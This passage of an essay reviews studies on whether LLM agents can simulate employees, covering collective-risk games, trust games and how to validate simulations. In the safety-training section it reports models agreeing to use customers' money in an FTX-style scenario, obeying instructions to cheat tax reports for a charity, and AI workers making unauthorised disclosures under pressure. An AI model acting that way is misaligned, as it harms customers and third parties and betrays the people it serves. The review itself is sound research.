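*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a collective-risk game in which each player can pay 1 towards preventing a disaster. If at least half of the group pays, everyone receives 2, so an agent that doesn't pay is betting that enough others will. In a team of four with two payers, the payers end up with 2 each and the others with 3. If one payer stops, the other ends up with 0 and the three non-payers with 1 each.

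The language models wrote strategies in ordinary language, under instructions to be either collective or selfish, and then translated each one into a program that played 20 rounds in the model's place. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each produced 512 strategies of each kind. Researchers can read the strategies before running them, and the method needs little enough compute to simulate groups of 256. But the strategies are fixed rules, so they share the limits of older agent-based models.

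In short four-player games covering every possible sequence of moves by the other players, the collective strategies paid 70 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the model, and the selfish ones 19 to 24 percent. Groups did best with a roughly even mix of the two, because payments beyond the required half are wasted. The mix did not last when Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever earned more. In groups of four, 82 percent of users ended up with selfish strategies, and the group's earnings were 57 percent of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of 64, 91 percent ended up with selfish strategies, and earnings were 23 percent of the way.

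A company where staff copy the colleagues with the biggest bonuses might drift the same way, and faster in large departments, where one person's restraint rarely changes the outcome. But Willis and colleagues designed the simulation to study AI assistants acting for different users, and it provides no evidence about how employees copy one another. The disaster is also certain when too few players contribute. A small change to the code could make it happen only some of the time, so that the agents would have to weigh an actual risk.

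### Safety training and selfish personas

Companies train assistants to be honest and avoid causing harm, so an LLM agent may do the safety check even where many employees would skip it.

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked leading chatbots to play 800 fictional characters and used a language model to score how well they stayed in character. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between flawed but good people (3.14) and egoists (2.71), who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm. An employee who skips a check for a bonus is much closer to an egoist than a villain. The models also tended to replace scheming with open aggression, so a simulated office might have many open arguments but no covert misconduct, such as falsified expense claims.

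Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which is plausible. But they did not compare the same model with and without it, and they studied characters from novels, who are a poor guide to how office staff behave.

Safety training does not prevent all misconduct. *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024) uses a scenario based on the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A model plays the chief executive of a firm that trades seashells, and the head of trading asks to use customers' money to cover a loan. In 500 runs per model, o1-preview agreed to use at least some of the money 10 percent of the time, GPT-4 Turbo 41 percent and GPT-4o-mini 47 percent. The other nine models agreed at least 75 percent of the time, and one of them, GPT-4o, almost always agreed.

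Many of the models either did not consistently recognise the request as illegal or unethical, or weighed the breach of trust against the profit like any other risk. Safety training may therefore suppress misconduct mainly when the model recognises it. For example, a simulated employee could refuse to steal from the till but still approve an untested product.

Unlike the games above, the scenario includes a gamble with other people's money. Biancotti and colleagues also varied seven features of the prompt, including the executive's attitude to risk, the expected profit and the strength of regulation. These three consistently shifted decisions in the direction economic theory predicts, although by different amounts in different models. This suggests that agents can respond sensibly to risk and oversight even when their overall rate of misconduct is far from any human rate. However, the scenario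 is a single decision by a chief executive, and the models are from 2025 or earlier.

If a researcher finds the agents too honest, writing selfishness or boldness into the persona can easily overcorrect. *Shifting Power* (Vidler and Walsh, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to decide whether clients in a simulated bond market wanted to trade. In a conventional version without a language model, clients traded 90 percent of their assets. When the prompt suggested a slight aversion to trading, all trading stopped, though cautious investors still trade sometimes. Similarly, an agent described as "willing to cut corners" might skip every check, while employees who cut corners still do some of theirs.

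AI systems also react strongly to such cues when they work as themselves rather than simulate employees. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave AI workers 210 tasks under 16 organisational conditions. The rate of unauthorised disclosure rose from 16.5 percent with no bad influences to 60.1 percent with two, such as a pushy supervisor and peers who excuse shortcuts, then fell to 50.3 percent with three. Some of the bad influences directly encouraged the misconduct. Luo and colleagues note similarities to research on employees but say the mechanisms are not equivalent, so these figures are not evidence about people.

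### Comparisons with people

None of these simulations had a human comparison group. There also seems to be no published study that compares LLM agents with employees, or with people in an experiment, when they can take risks at their colleagues' expense.

The closest comparison is *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), which studied cheating on someone else's orders. Participants wrote instructions for reporting die rolls, where higher reports earned more money, and other people and several language models carried them out. In a second task, the people and models carrying out instructions reported income subject to a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross, so cheating reduced the amount the charity received. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, people obeyed about 25 to 40 percent of the time, even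 though they earned more by obeying, while the models obeyed about 60 to 95 percent of the time.

The models were thus less honest than people, although safety training might lead one to expect the opposite. They probably cheated because they follow instructions, since they also reported honestly when told to. A simulated employee could therefore be less honest than a real one when a simulated boss asks for false figures, and more honest otherwise. However, the participants were recruited online, and neither task involved the risk of an accident.

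Köbis and colleagues also found that people asked for more cheating when they did not have to state it explicitly. About 95 percent of people were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, but only about 15 percent asked for full accuracy when they delegated the reports to a machine by setting a dial between accuracy and profit. Researchers could try to reproduce this pattern in a simulation of managers.

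A direct test of self-interested risk-taking would be fairly simple. Groups of five people could play the safety-check game for real money, with faults that cost 40 or 100 and different chances of getting caught, and LLM agents without selfish personas could play the same game. Researchers would compare how often people and agents skip the check and how much each added inspection changes their behaviour. An employer can work out without a language model that a bonus rewards skipping the check. The simulation is needed only to estimate how many employees would skip it, and no human data yet support that estimate.

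## Trust between colleagues and in managers

Suppose Raj, from the invented payroll team, promises to help Ines on Thursday afternoon. Ines can rely on him and promise a customer Friday delivery, or she can ask the customer for another week. If she relies on him and he doesn't turn up, she is the one who has to face the customer.

A widely used definition of trust at work centers on this exposure to someone else's choices. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. In this model, Ines trusts Raj because she thinks he knows the software well enough to be useful (competence, or ability), wishes her well (benevolence) and keeps his word (integrity). Her propensity to trust people also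 affects how much she trusts him, especially before she knows much about him.

Trust then leads her to take risks in the relationship, such as promising the Friday delivery. How much she risks also depends on how risky the situation looks. Baer, Sessions and colleagues (2022) give two everyday examples of such risks: relying on a coworker for an important task and telling a coworker something sensitive.

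### What trust is not

Trust is Ines's attitude toward Raj, and she can be wrong about whether he is trustworthy. Trust also differs from general optimism about people, since Ines may believe that most people are decent and still not rely on Raj.

Cooperation is easy to confuse with trust, particularly in a simulation that records only actions. Mayer and colleagues point out that an employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish that colleague for harming her. She takes little risk, so she needs little trust. Agents under constant inspection could therefore appear to trust each other when they cooperate only because they are monitored. Predictability isn't enough for trust either. If a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, employees can predict his reaction and will avoid telling him.

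McAllister (1995) distinguished trust based on judgement, such as evidence that a colleague is competent, from trust based on feeling, such as a sense that the colleague cares. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007) link competence and integrity to the first kind and benevolence to the second. In the 132 samples they combined, perceived trustworthiness and the propensity to trust still predicted risk-taking and job performance after accounting for trust, so trust explains only part of the connection between trustworthiness and behaviour. One reason is that trustworthy colleagues and leaders also inspire emotional commitment, which affects behaviour separately. The results held for trust in both leaders and coworkers.

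This is a problem for simulations that reduce trust to one number. CareerAgent's trust scores, for example, reflect only whether colleagues put in their hours, so an agent can't learn from the scores whether a colleague is kind or honest.

Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, studied real employees for 14 months. They found that a more acceptable appraisal system increased employees' trust in top management by improving their view of management's ability, benevolence and integrity. A simulated workforce would be useful if it could predict effects like this one.

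### The trust game

Economists usually measure trust with money. In a common version of the trust game, one player receives $10 and can send any part of it to a second player. The experimenter triples the amount, and the second player decides how much to return. If the first player sends $5, the second receives $15. If the second returns $7.50, the first ends up with $12.50 and the second with $7.50. If the second returns nothing, the first ends up with $5 and the second with $15. The first player needs a third of the tripled money back to break even. A selfish second player would return nothing, and a selfish first player who expects this would send nothing.

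The usual measure of trust in the trust game is the amount the first player sends, but a generous player may send money without expecting any back. Researchers can separate trust from generosity with a version in which the second player cannot return anything. In one human experiment, people sent an average of $6.00 in the trust game and $3.60 in this version, so the chance of a return accounted for only about $2.40.

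The game also leaves out much of working life. The players usually have no history, whereas Ines may remember three earlier promises that Raj kept. The players also have equal rank, but a manager can inspect an employee's work and influence her pay, and she can do neither to him. A player who distrusts the other can keep the $10, but an employee may need a colleague's approval whether she trusts him or not. Coworkers may also hear about a betrayal within hours, whereas nobody outside the game learns of one.

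### An early comparison with people

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, used several variants of the trust game to compare LLM agents with people. They tested GPT-4, several versions of GPT-3.5, and the open models Llama 2 and Vicuna, all now obsolete. They used GPT-4 to write 53 personas for the agents, each with a name, age, job and background.

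Xie and colleagues introduced the term "behavioural alignment" for agents that respond to the same factors as people and show similar patterns over time. They examined three factors: the chance of getting something back, the size of the risk, and a preference for relying on a person rather than on luck. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour was highly aligned with people's.

GPT-4's responses changed in the same direction as people's, but often by a different amount. GPT-4 agents sent $6.90 when the other player could return money and $6.30 when that player could not. This $0.60 difference is a quarter of the difference among people, so most of GPT-4's apparent trust could be generosity. GPT-4 agents also favored taking a risk on a person rather than a lottery more strongly than people did. When the chance of success was 46 percent in both cases, 54 percent of people took the risk on another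 person and 29 percent took it on a lottery, compared with 72 and 21 percent of GPT-4 agents.

In the risk test, a player could take a safe $10 or trust a partner. A trustworthy partner left both with $15, while an untrustworthy one took $22 and left the player with $8. If *p* is the chance that the partner is trustworthy, trusting earns more than $10 on average when 15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) > 10, or when *p* is above about 29 percent. GPT-4 agents trusted more often as *p* rose, and their trust curve was the closest to that of humans. Smaller models such as Vicuna-13B often failed to respond to the risk.

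Xie and colleagues also had 16 pairs of GPT-4 agents play repeatedly and looked for three patterns common among people: the second player usually returns more than the first sent, the share returned stays fairly stable, and the amounts do not fluctuate often. Each pattern appeared in at least 14 of the 16 pairs. But a pair in which one agent sent $5 and the other returned $7 in every round would show all three, so finding them does not show how an agent reacts to betrayal.

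### Trust in a senior manager

Researchers have also tested later models in a situation closer to office life. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) ran 43,200 simulations, testing five models from OpenAI and Google in each of five scenarios. One scenario concerned an employee's trust in a senior manager. The others concerned a loan to a friend's business, a donation to a friend's non-profit, a trip instructor and a babysitter. The descriptions of these people varied in competence, benevolence, integrity, age, gender and religion. About 1,000 people recruited online, some 200 per scenario, answered the same questions.

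In the manager scenario, the models rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with four statements, such as that they would let the manager have complete control over their future in the company. They then rated the manager's competence, benevolence and integrity. The coefficients below show how much trust rises when one of these three ratings rises by a point and the other two, age, gender and religion stay the same.

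| | Competence | Benevolence | Integrity | Variation in trust explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| o3-mini | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 75% |
| People | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 62% |

Competence and integrity increased trust among both people and models. Benevolence had a clear separate effect in every model but no detectable effect among people. A company that relied on these models might therefore overestimate how much trust a manager would gain by seeming kinder.

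Lerman and Dover conclude that the models are more extreme and rigid than people. The evidence that they are more extreme is strong. Describing the manager as competent rather than incompetent raised the models' ratings of the manager's competence by an average of 3.58 points out of a possible 4, compared with 1.57 points for people.

The evidence for rigidity is weaker in the manager scenario than in the other scenarios. The three ratings and the demographic details explained 62 percent of the variation in people's trust in the manager, not far below the figures for the models. For the babysitter, they explained only 21 percent among people and between 56 and 84 percent in the models. Part of the difference between people and models arises because two hundred people differ in personality and experience, while repeated runs of one model without personas do not. People and models also rated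 trust and trustworthiness in the same session, which may have strengthened the link between the two ratings.

A difference that matters more for simulation is that people's ratings of a manager's traits were more strongly correlated than the models' ratings. People who thought the manager was kind usually thought the manager was honest too, with a correlation of 0.72 between the two ratings, compared with 0.13 to 0.57 for the models. The correlation between competence and integrity was 0.54 for people and 0.00 to 0.35 for the models. If a manager handles a project badly, real employees may start to doubt the manager's honesty as well, and a simulation could miss this.

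Age, gender and religion had little effect on trust in the manager. Only GPT-4o mini showed any significant effects, and none exceeded 0.06 points. The effects were large in the loan scenario, where every model offered men about $1,900 to $7,700 more than women, and 60-year-olds about $10,800 to $34,700 more than 20-year-olds. Four of the five models offered Jewish applicants significantly more than Christian ones, while GPT-5 offered Muslim applicants about $6,200 less and GPT-4o mini about $5,000 less.

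People showed no significant bias in the loan scenario, but only 201 took part, compared with about 1,700 runs per model. Their estimated gender difference was about $4,300 in favour of women, similar in size to some of the models' biases but too uncertain to count as a finding. The results are therefore stronger evidence of bias in the models than of its absence in people. An employer who simulates decisions about money or other resources should swap the ages, genders and religions in the personas and check whether the results change.

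The manager scenario is not yet a simulated workforce. In the prompt, a worker described the manager and asked for an opinion, so the model started as an adviser rather than an employee with a work history. The human participants also judged an imaginary manager, unlike the employees in the 1999 field study.

### Stated trust and trusting action

Agents risk nothing by giving a high trust rating, so an employer needs to know whether agents that give one would also hand over an important task or admit a mistake.

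In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) compared what agents said about trust with how they acted. The researchers tried to build trust between two agents running on the same model through small talk, a prewritten conversation or a prompt describing a long collaboration. They then gave one agent a trust questionnaire, investment games with up to $100,000 at stake, and arguments meant to change its mind.

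The different measures of trust often gave conflicting results. After small talk, GPT-4o reported much more faith in its partner but invested little more. DeepSeek-V3's questionnaire answers barely changed, yet it became easier to persuade and invested less when the stakes were high. Across the different ways of building trust, scores on one type of measure were either barely correlated or strongly negatively correlated with scores on another.

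Buyl and colleagues suspect that agents report trust partly to please whoever they talk to. That seems plausible, although being easy to persuade is a questionable sign of trust. Researchers also disagree about how well surveys predict people's behaviour in trust games, so a gap between what agents say and what they do could be realistic, but a simulation would have to reproduce the size of the human gap. Until somebody shows that it does, questionnaire scores from simulated employees, such as those for daily team trust in Vaid and Whillans's work, are poor evidence of what those employees would risk.

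In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) compared agents' apologies with their later actions. They told pairs of agents how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had just ended, and each agent decided whether to apologise and gave a reason. Both then saw the messages and chose whether to cooperate. The table shows the results when one agent had defected against a cooperative partner and then apologised.

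| Model playing both sides | Apologiser cooperates next | Betrayed partner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always followed an apology with cooperation, while Mistral did so less than half the time. Agents' stated reasons predicted cooperation no more reliably. When agents that had betrayed a partner said they wanted to repair trust, both players cooperated in about 74 percent of the next rounds with Claude but 23 percent with Mistral. With Mistral, both players defected in about half of those rounds.

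In a further experiment, agents could take on some of their partner's penalty points as compensation. People tend to see an apology as more sincere when the person apologizing gives something up, but the agents' reactions varied widely. GPT-5.5 compensated a betrayed partner in 29 of 30 trials, and both players cooperated after all 29. Mistral compensated its partner in all 30, and the partner cooperated only once. With Claude, both players cooperated in 3 of 14 trials with compensation and 9 of 16 without it. The agents chose whether to compensate, so these figures do not show that compensation caused the response. But a company could reach opposite conclusions about whether managers should make amends after a broken promise, depending on which model it used to simulate its staff.

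### Losing trust and regaining it

Ufeoshi and colleagues described each betrayal to the agents and recorded only the next move, so their results cannot show how trust changes over time. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes an experiment in which two older models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, tended not to defect first and kept cooperating until their opponent defected more than about 30 percent of the time.

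In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) tested newer models over a series of games. Four agents had to combine the answers to four puzzles into a password. Three of the agents used the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that determined when it made mistakes. An agent could pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle. Submitting a wrong password was fatal, but if nobody submitted a password, the program eliminated an agent at random.

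Chen measured trust by how much less the agents checked a teammate's answers than the same model did without memory of earlier games. This fits the definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, because an agent that doesn't check risks its life on the teammate's answer. The table gives the average number of checks per game. The last column covers the games after a first game in which the scripted teammate made a mistake.

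| Model | No memory of earlier games | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong once, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four larger models learned to trust a reliable teammate. Three of them remained less trusting of a teammate that started badly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking that teammate about as much as it would a stranger. Chen found that trust generally recovered more slowly than it formed, and notes that people also weigh bad impressions more heavily than good ones. Sonnet is an exception, since one early mistake did not change how much it checked.

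The timing of mistakes also affected which teammate the agents checked. Sonnet aimed 57 percent of its later checks at a teammate's puzzle when that teammate had failed in the first two games, but only 24 percent when the failures came in the first and fifth games. The total number of checks was nearly the same, so consecutive failures made the agents more suspicious of that teammate but not more cautious overall. Chen suggests that two failures in a row turn into a simple story about an unreliable teammate. If so, the effect may depend on how the program summarises past games.

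After one early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed almost half its checks at the teammate responsible. Opus spread its checks more evenly, and it checked the other teammates more than it did when nobody had failed. Depending on the model, one careless employee in a simulated office could therefore damage trust in the whole team or only in that person.

The similarity to people extends only to the general pattern, because Chen had no human players and ran each sequence of failures only ten times. The failures were wrong answers to arithmetic puzzles, which cast doubt on competence but not honesty. Research on people suggests that repairing trust depends on the kind of failure that damaged it, so these results may not apply to a manager who lied about redundancies.

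Better reasoning may not make simulated trust more human. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios in which they had to decide when to rely on, check or help an imperfect partner. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best possible choice at all three stages in 97 percent of scenarios. Other models often paid for unnecessary protection. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of 32 cases where testing was not worth the cost.

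A simulated manager based on Sonnet might therefore inspect staff too often, while one based on Sol would inspect them almost exactly as often as it should. Chu and Huang compared the models with a mathematical optimum, so an employer can't learn from either simulation how often real managers would inspect their staff. A real manager could plausibly still double-check an accountant's figures after ten years without an error, though doing so is far from optimal.

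## What it means for a simulation to match human behaviour

Suppose a simulated payroll team spends twice as many hours helping one another after the firm introduces a team bonus. A manager who introduces the real bonus because of this result relies on six premises:

1. Each agent responds to its situation as a person would.
2. The agents differ from one another as people do.
3. Their choices combine into a group result as people's choices do.
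4. The result does not depend on incidental wording in the prompts.
5. The model is not repeating a published finding from its training text.
6. What holds in the simulated game also holds at work.

A manager who is 90 percent sure of each of the six premises, and treats them as independent, should be only 53 percent sure that all six are true. Researchers can check the first three by comparing agents with people who play the same game, though the result depends on what they compare.

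### Five kinds of match

The table lists five kinds of match, ordered by how strongly they support a policy decision, weakest first. The examples use teams of four in which each person has 20 spare hours a month.

| Kind of match | Example |
|---|---|
| Looks plausible | Raj's excuse for not helping sounds like a real colleague's |
| Matches the average | Agents and people both give 10 hours on average |
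| Matches the spread | Similar shares of agents and people give nothing, half or everything |
| Matches the decision rule | Agents and people both give 5 hours less when their colleagues stop helping |
| Matches the effect of an intervention | A team bonus adds 3 hours for both agents and people |

A simulation can achieve a stronger match without the weaker ones. If agents give 4 hours more than real employees do, both with and without a bonus, the simulation gets the average wrong but the effect of the bonus right. A manager can still use it to decide on the bonus.

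Many simulations are tested only for whether they seem plausible. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which LLM agents interact to reproduce human social behaviour. Fifteen relied only on subjective checks, such as raters' opinions or a loose resemblance to known social patterns, and 22 used such checks as their main evidence. Some researchers asked a language model to judge how realistic the agents were. Human raters are not much more reliable, because they struggle to tell generated text from human text even when computer analysis finds clear differences.

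Larooij and Törnberg judge a simulation by whether it is accurate enough for its purpose. Validation should test the outcome or mechanism being studied, use human data, and hold up over repeated runs. By this standard, realistic office chat is not evidence about the effect of a bonus. Most of the 35 studies reported only one run, which cost only partly excuses. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a run with 100 agents and 100,000 model calls cost about $5 with a cheap model in mid-2025. At that price, fully exploring two settings with 1,000 runs would have cost $5,000, but repeating a single set-up twenty times would have cost $100.

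Researchers also check averages more often than differences between individuals. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 prominent simulations, 14 of which included some comparison with human or real-world evidence. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked how much individuals varied, and most of those found that agents varied less than people.

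Language models tend to act like a typical member of a group and leave out rare behaviour, because training rewards them for predicting the most likely text. Wu and colleagues call this the "average persona" problem. In the game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average, for example, GPT-4's most common guesses were 33, 50 and 66, the same as people's, but it chose other numbers much less often than people did. Wu and colleagues add that giving agents diverse personas does not guarantee diverse behaviour, so researchers have to measure what the agents do.

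### Why the same average can hide different behaviour

Three hypothetical teams of four each average 10 hours of help per person per month. In the first team, everyone gives 10 hours out of habit. In the second, two people give 20 hours and two give nothing. In the third, each person gives the average of what the others gave the month before, which is currently 10 hours.

The manager then runs a one-month campaign that persuades everyone in all three teams to give 16 hours. When it ends, the habitual helpers return to 10 hours each, and the divided team returns to two people giving 20 and two giving nothing. But members of the third team have just seen their colleagues give 16 hours, so they keep giving 16 in the following months.

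No one could have predicted this from the average before the campaign. The spread would have shown which team was divided, but the other two teams had identical records because everyone in them gave 10 hours every month. A researcher could tell those two apart only by seeing how their members react when something changes. This is why Larooij and Törnberg warn that a simulation which reproduces a group pattern shows only one way the pattern could arise, and that people may produce it in another way.

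### Agents and people on the same networks

The experiment in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (June 2026) allows a comparison at several of these levels. It used the networks and payoffs from a large human experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues. One network was a lattice, a regular grid in which each of the 625 players had four neighbours. The other was uneven, with 604 players who each had between 2 and 16 neighbours.

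Each round, players chose to cooperate or defect with all their neighbours at once. Two cooperating neighbours earned 7 each. A defector earned 10 from a cooperator, who earned nothing. Two defectors earned nothing. In a control version, the connections changed every round. The prompts called the options green and brown so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game.

The researchers first tested nine open-weight models on the lattice. The models cooperated at very different rates, and the researchers used Llama 4 for the rest of the study because it came closest to the human average. Its good match on the average is therefore partly a result of selection, since one of the nine could easily have landed near the human figure by chance. The spread and the decision rules are a fairer test because the researchers did not use them to choose the model.

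Llama 4 reproduced the general trend. Cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and it was similar on both fixed networks, as among people. On the lattice, the human and simulated cooperation rates correlated at 0.61, but their round-to-round changes correlated at only 0.28.

In the table, the average is the share of rounds in which players cooperated. The spread is the standard deviation between players, in percentage points.

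| Network | People: average | People: spread | Agents: average | Agents: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Uneven, fixed | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Lattice, changing | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Uneven, changing | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

On the fixed lattice, cooperation rates varied less than half as much among agents as among people. If both distributions are roughly bell-shaped, about two-thirds of the agents cooperated in 22 to 36 percent of rounds, compared with 20 to 54 percent for people. Telling agents that they were students, giving them a gender, or varying the temperature did little to increase the variation. Qwen3, another of the nine models, also produced too little variation.

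The agents' behaviour varied about as much as people's only on the fixed uneven network. This may be because the agents there had different numbers of neighbours and so faced different situations. If so, the variation came from the network and would not appear in a simulated office where everyone has a similar position.

The agents' decision rules matched people's less closely than their averages did. These rules give the probability that a player cooperates, based on the player's own last choice and the share of neighbours who had just cooperated. On the fixed lattice, the agents' probabilities differed from people's by an average of 39 percentage points after they had cooperated and 22 points after they had defected. When more of their neighbours had cooperated, agents that had just defected changed their likelihood of cooperating in the opposite direction from people.

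The table also provides a rough test of one intervention, keeping players' neighbours the same. People cooperated 7.6 points more with fixed neighbours on the lattice and 8.3 points more on the uneven network. Agents cooperated 5.3 points more on the lattice but 4.7 points less on the uneven network. The researchers ran most conditions only once, so these differences are uncertain.

### Adding players who choose at random

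Some people in the original experiment may have played at random, so the researchers replaced 20 percent of the agents with players who cooperated half the time, whatever happened. They also tried other percentages on the lattice. The table below gives three measures, all in percentage points. The first is the typical error in the group's cooperation rate from round to round. For the second, the researchers ranked the people and the agents from least to most cooperative and averaged the gaps between players of the same rank. The third is the average error in how players respond after cooperating.

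| Random players | Error in group rate | Gap between individuals | Error in response | Players repeat their last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 10.1 | 38.8 | 57.9% |
| 20% | 10.9 | 8.1 | 24.6 | 63.3% |
| 50% | 5.7 | 3.7 | 9.2 | 61.0% |
| 60% | 4.9 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 59.3% |
| 90% | 12.1 | 11.9 | 2.7 | 51.8% |
| Human figure | – | – | – | 64.0% |

With 20 percent random players, the agents became more like people on most measures, though the error in the group rate rose slightly. On the fixed uneven network, the gap between individuals also grew, from 9.1 to 9.5 points. The researchers suggest that inconsistent behaviour may be a necessary part of a realistic model of human cooperation, and they do not present random players as a fix.

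The higher percentages give more reason for caution. The simulation came closest to the human group rate and spread when 50 to 60 percent of its players chose at random, but it is implausible that people played that way. Random players cooperate half the time, so they raise an average that was too low. They also behave differently from the agents, which widens a spread that was too narrow. The fit improves because the new errors offset the old ones. The last column helps show this, because people repeated their previous choice more often than players in the half-random groups did.

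### How close is close enough?

People and agents on the fixed lattice differed by 7.7 points on average. Whether this is a match depends on the largest difference researchers will accept. They should set this margin before they see the results, based on how the simulation will be used. For example, a manager might introduce a policy only if it raises cooperation by at least 10 points. An error of 10 points could then reverse the decision, so the margin should be smaller, perhaps 5 points.

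The usual significance test is a poor way to establish that a simulation matches human behaviour. Its null hypothesis is that there is no difference, so a small study can find "no significant difference" merely because it has too little data. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as a chosen margin, and the simulation passes only if the data rule out a difference that large.

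With 625 players in each group and spreads of 17.0 and 6.9 points, the standard error of the difference is

√(17.0² ÷ 625 + 6.9² ÷ 625) ≈ 0.73 points.

The 90 percent confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of 7.7, from about 6.5 to 8.9 points. A simulation passes the usual form of the test if the whole interval lies within the margin. Llama 4 would therefore pass with a margin of 10 points and fail with a margin of 5.

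If there had been only ten people and ten agents, with the same averages and spreads, the interval would run from about −3 to 18 points. An ordinary test would find no significant difference, and a careless researcher might conclude that the agents behaved like people. The equivalence test would fail with either margin, because the data could not rule out a difference of 18 points.

The calculation for 625 players overstates the certainty of its result because it assumes the players are independent. Neighbours influence one another, so a network of 625 players provides less information than 625 people who never meet. A proper test would compare many separate human groups with many separate simulated ones. Researchers should also set a margin for the spread. If they required the agents' standard deviation to be at least 80 percent of the human one, the fixed lattice would clearly fail, because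 its agents' standard deviation is only 41 percent of the human one.

### Small errors and wrong conclusions about policy

Fairly accurate predictions of individual behaviour can still misstate the effect of a policy. Suppose real employees contribute 8 hours without a bonus and 10 with it, while simulated employees contribute 7 and 11. Each prediction is off by one hour, and if both conditions have the same number of employees, the overall average is correct. But the simulated bonus adds 4 hours, twice the real effect of 2.

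Hullman and colleagues explain that errors that average out to zero still distort an estimated effect if they are related to whatever the researcher is studying, in this case the bonus. They cite an example from Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled data with 90 percent accuracy. An analysis that treated these labels as correct was off by about 30 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

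Hullman and colleagues, drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, set two conditions for replacing people entirely with a model. The model must not have seen the experimental situations in training, and the replacement must not change the averages researchers use to calculate the effect. The second condition is very hard to verify for a new policy without human results, and a firm that already had those results would not need the simulation.

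A less ambitious option is to combine a small human sample with many simulated answers and correct for the model's errors. One method estimates the average as

human average − λ × (model's average for the same people − model's average for a larger group).

Suppose 100 randomly chosen employees give 8 hours of help on average. The model predicts 10 hours for the same employees and 11 for a much larger group from the same workforce. With λ set to 1, the corrected estimate is 8 − (10 − 11) = 9 hours. The model's tendency to predict 2 hours too many cancels out, leaving its evidence that the sample was slightly less helpful than the workforce as a whole. Researchers choose a smaller λ when the model predicts people poorly, so that a bad model has little influence on the estimate.

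The gains so far are modest. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. The method also assumes that responses are independent, which is reasonable for a survey but not for a team whose members react to one another. A firm would probably have to treat each team as a single observation, and so would need human data from many teams.

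### When differences between people change the group

Variety among employees matters most when one person's behaviour can prompt another's. Suppose each of ten employees will help with a shared project once enough colleagues are helping. The first needs no other helpers, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on, up to nine for the tenth. The first employee starts, so the second joins, then the third, until all ten are helping.

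On average, these employees need 4.5 others to be helping before they join. If a simulation gives all ten agents this average, nobody ever helps. A much smaller error can distort the result nearly as much. If the simulation makes the second employee wait for two other helpers instead of one, only the first employee ever helps, even though the average has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

Wu and colleagues accept that some group patterns can emerge without varied agents. In Thomas Schelling's well-known model, neighbourhoods become segregated even when everyone has the same preferences. They therefore want researchers to limit their claims to what the agents' variety can support. A simulation with the right average but too little spread may still show the direction of a group trend, but its exact percentages are less reliable, and what happens to any single agent is less reliable still. Most of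 the studies they reviewed made only broad claims about groups. Nine addressed questions that depend heavily on differences between individuals, but only four of these checked both the average and the spread.

Realistic agents also make it harder to understand why a group behaves as it does. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, in *Too human to model* (2026), imagine rebuilding a classic model of how new products spread. In the original, the share of people who adopt a product in a given year is

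(p + q × share who already have it) × share who do not,

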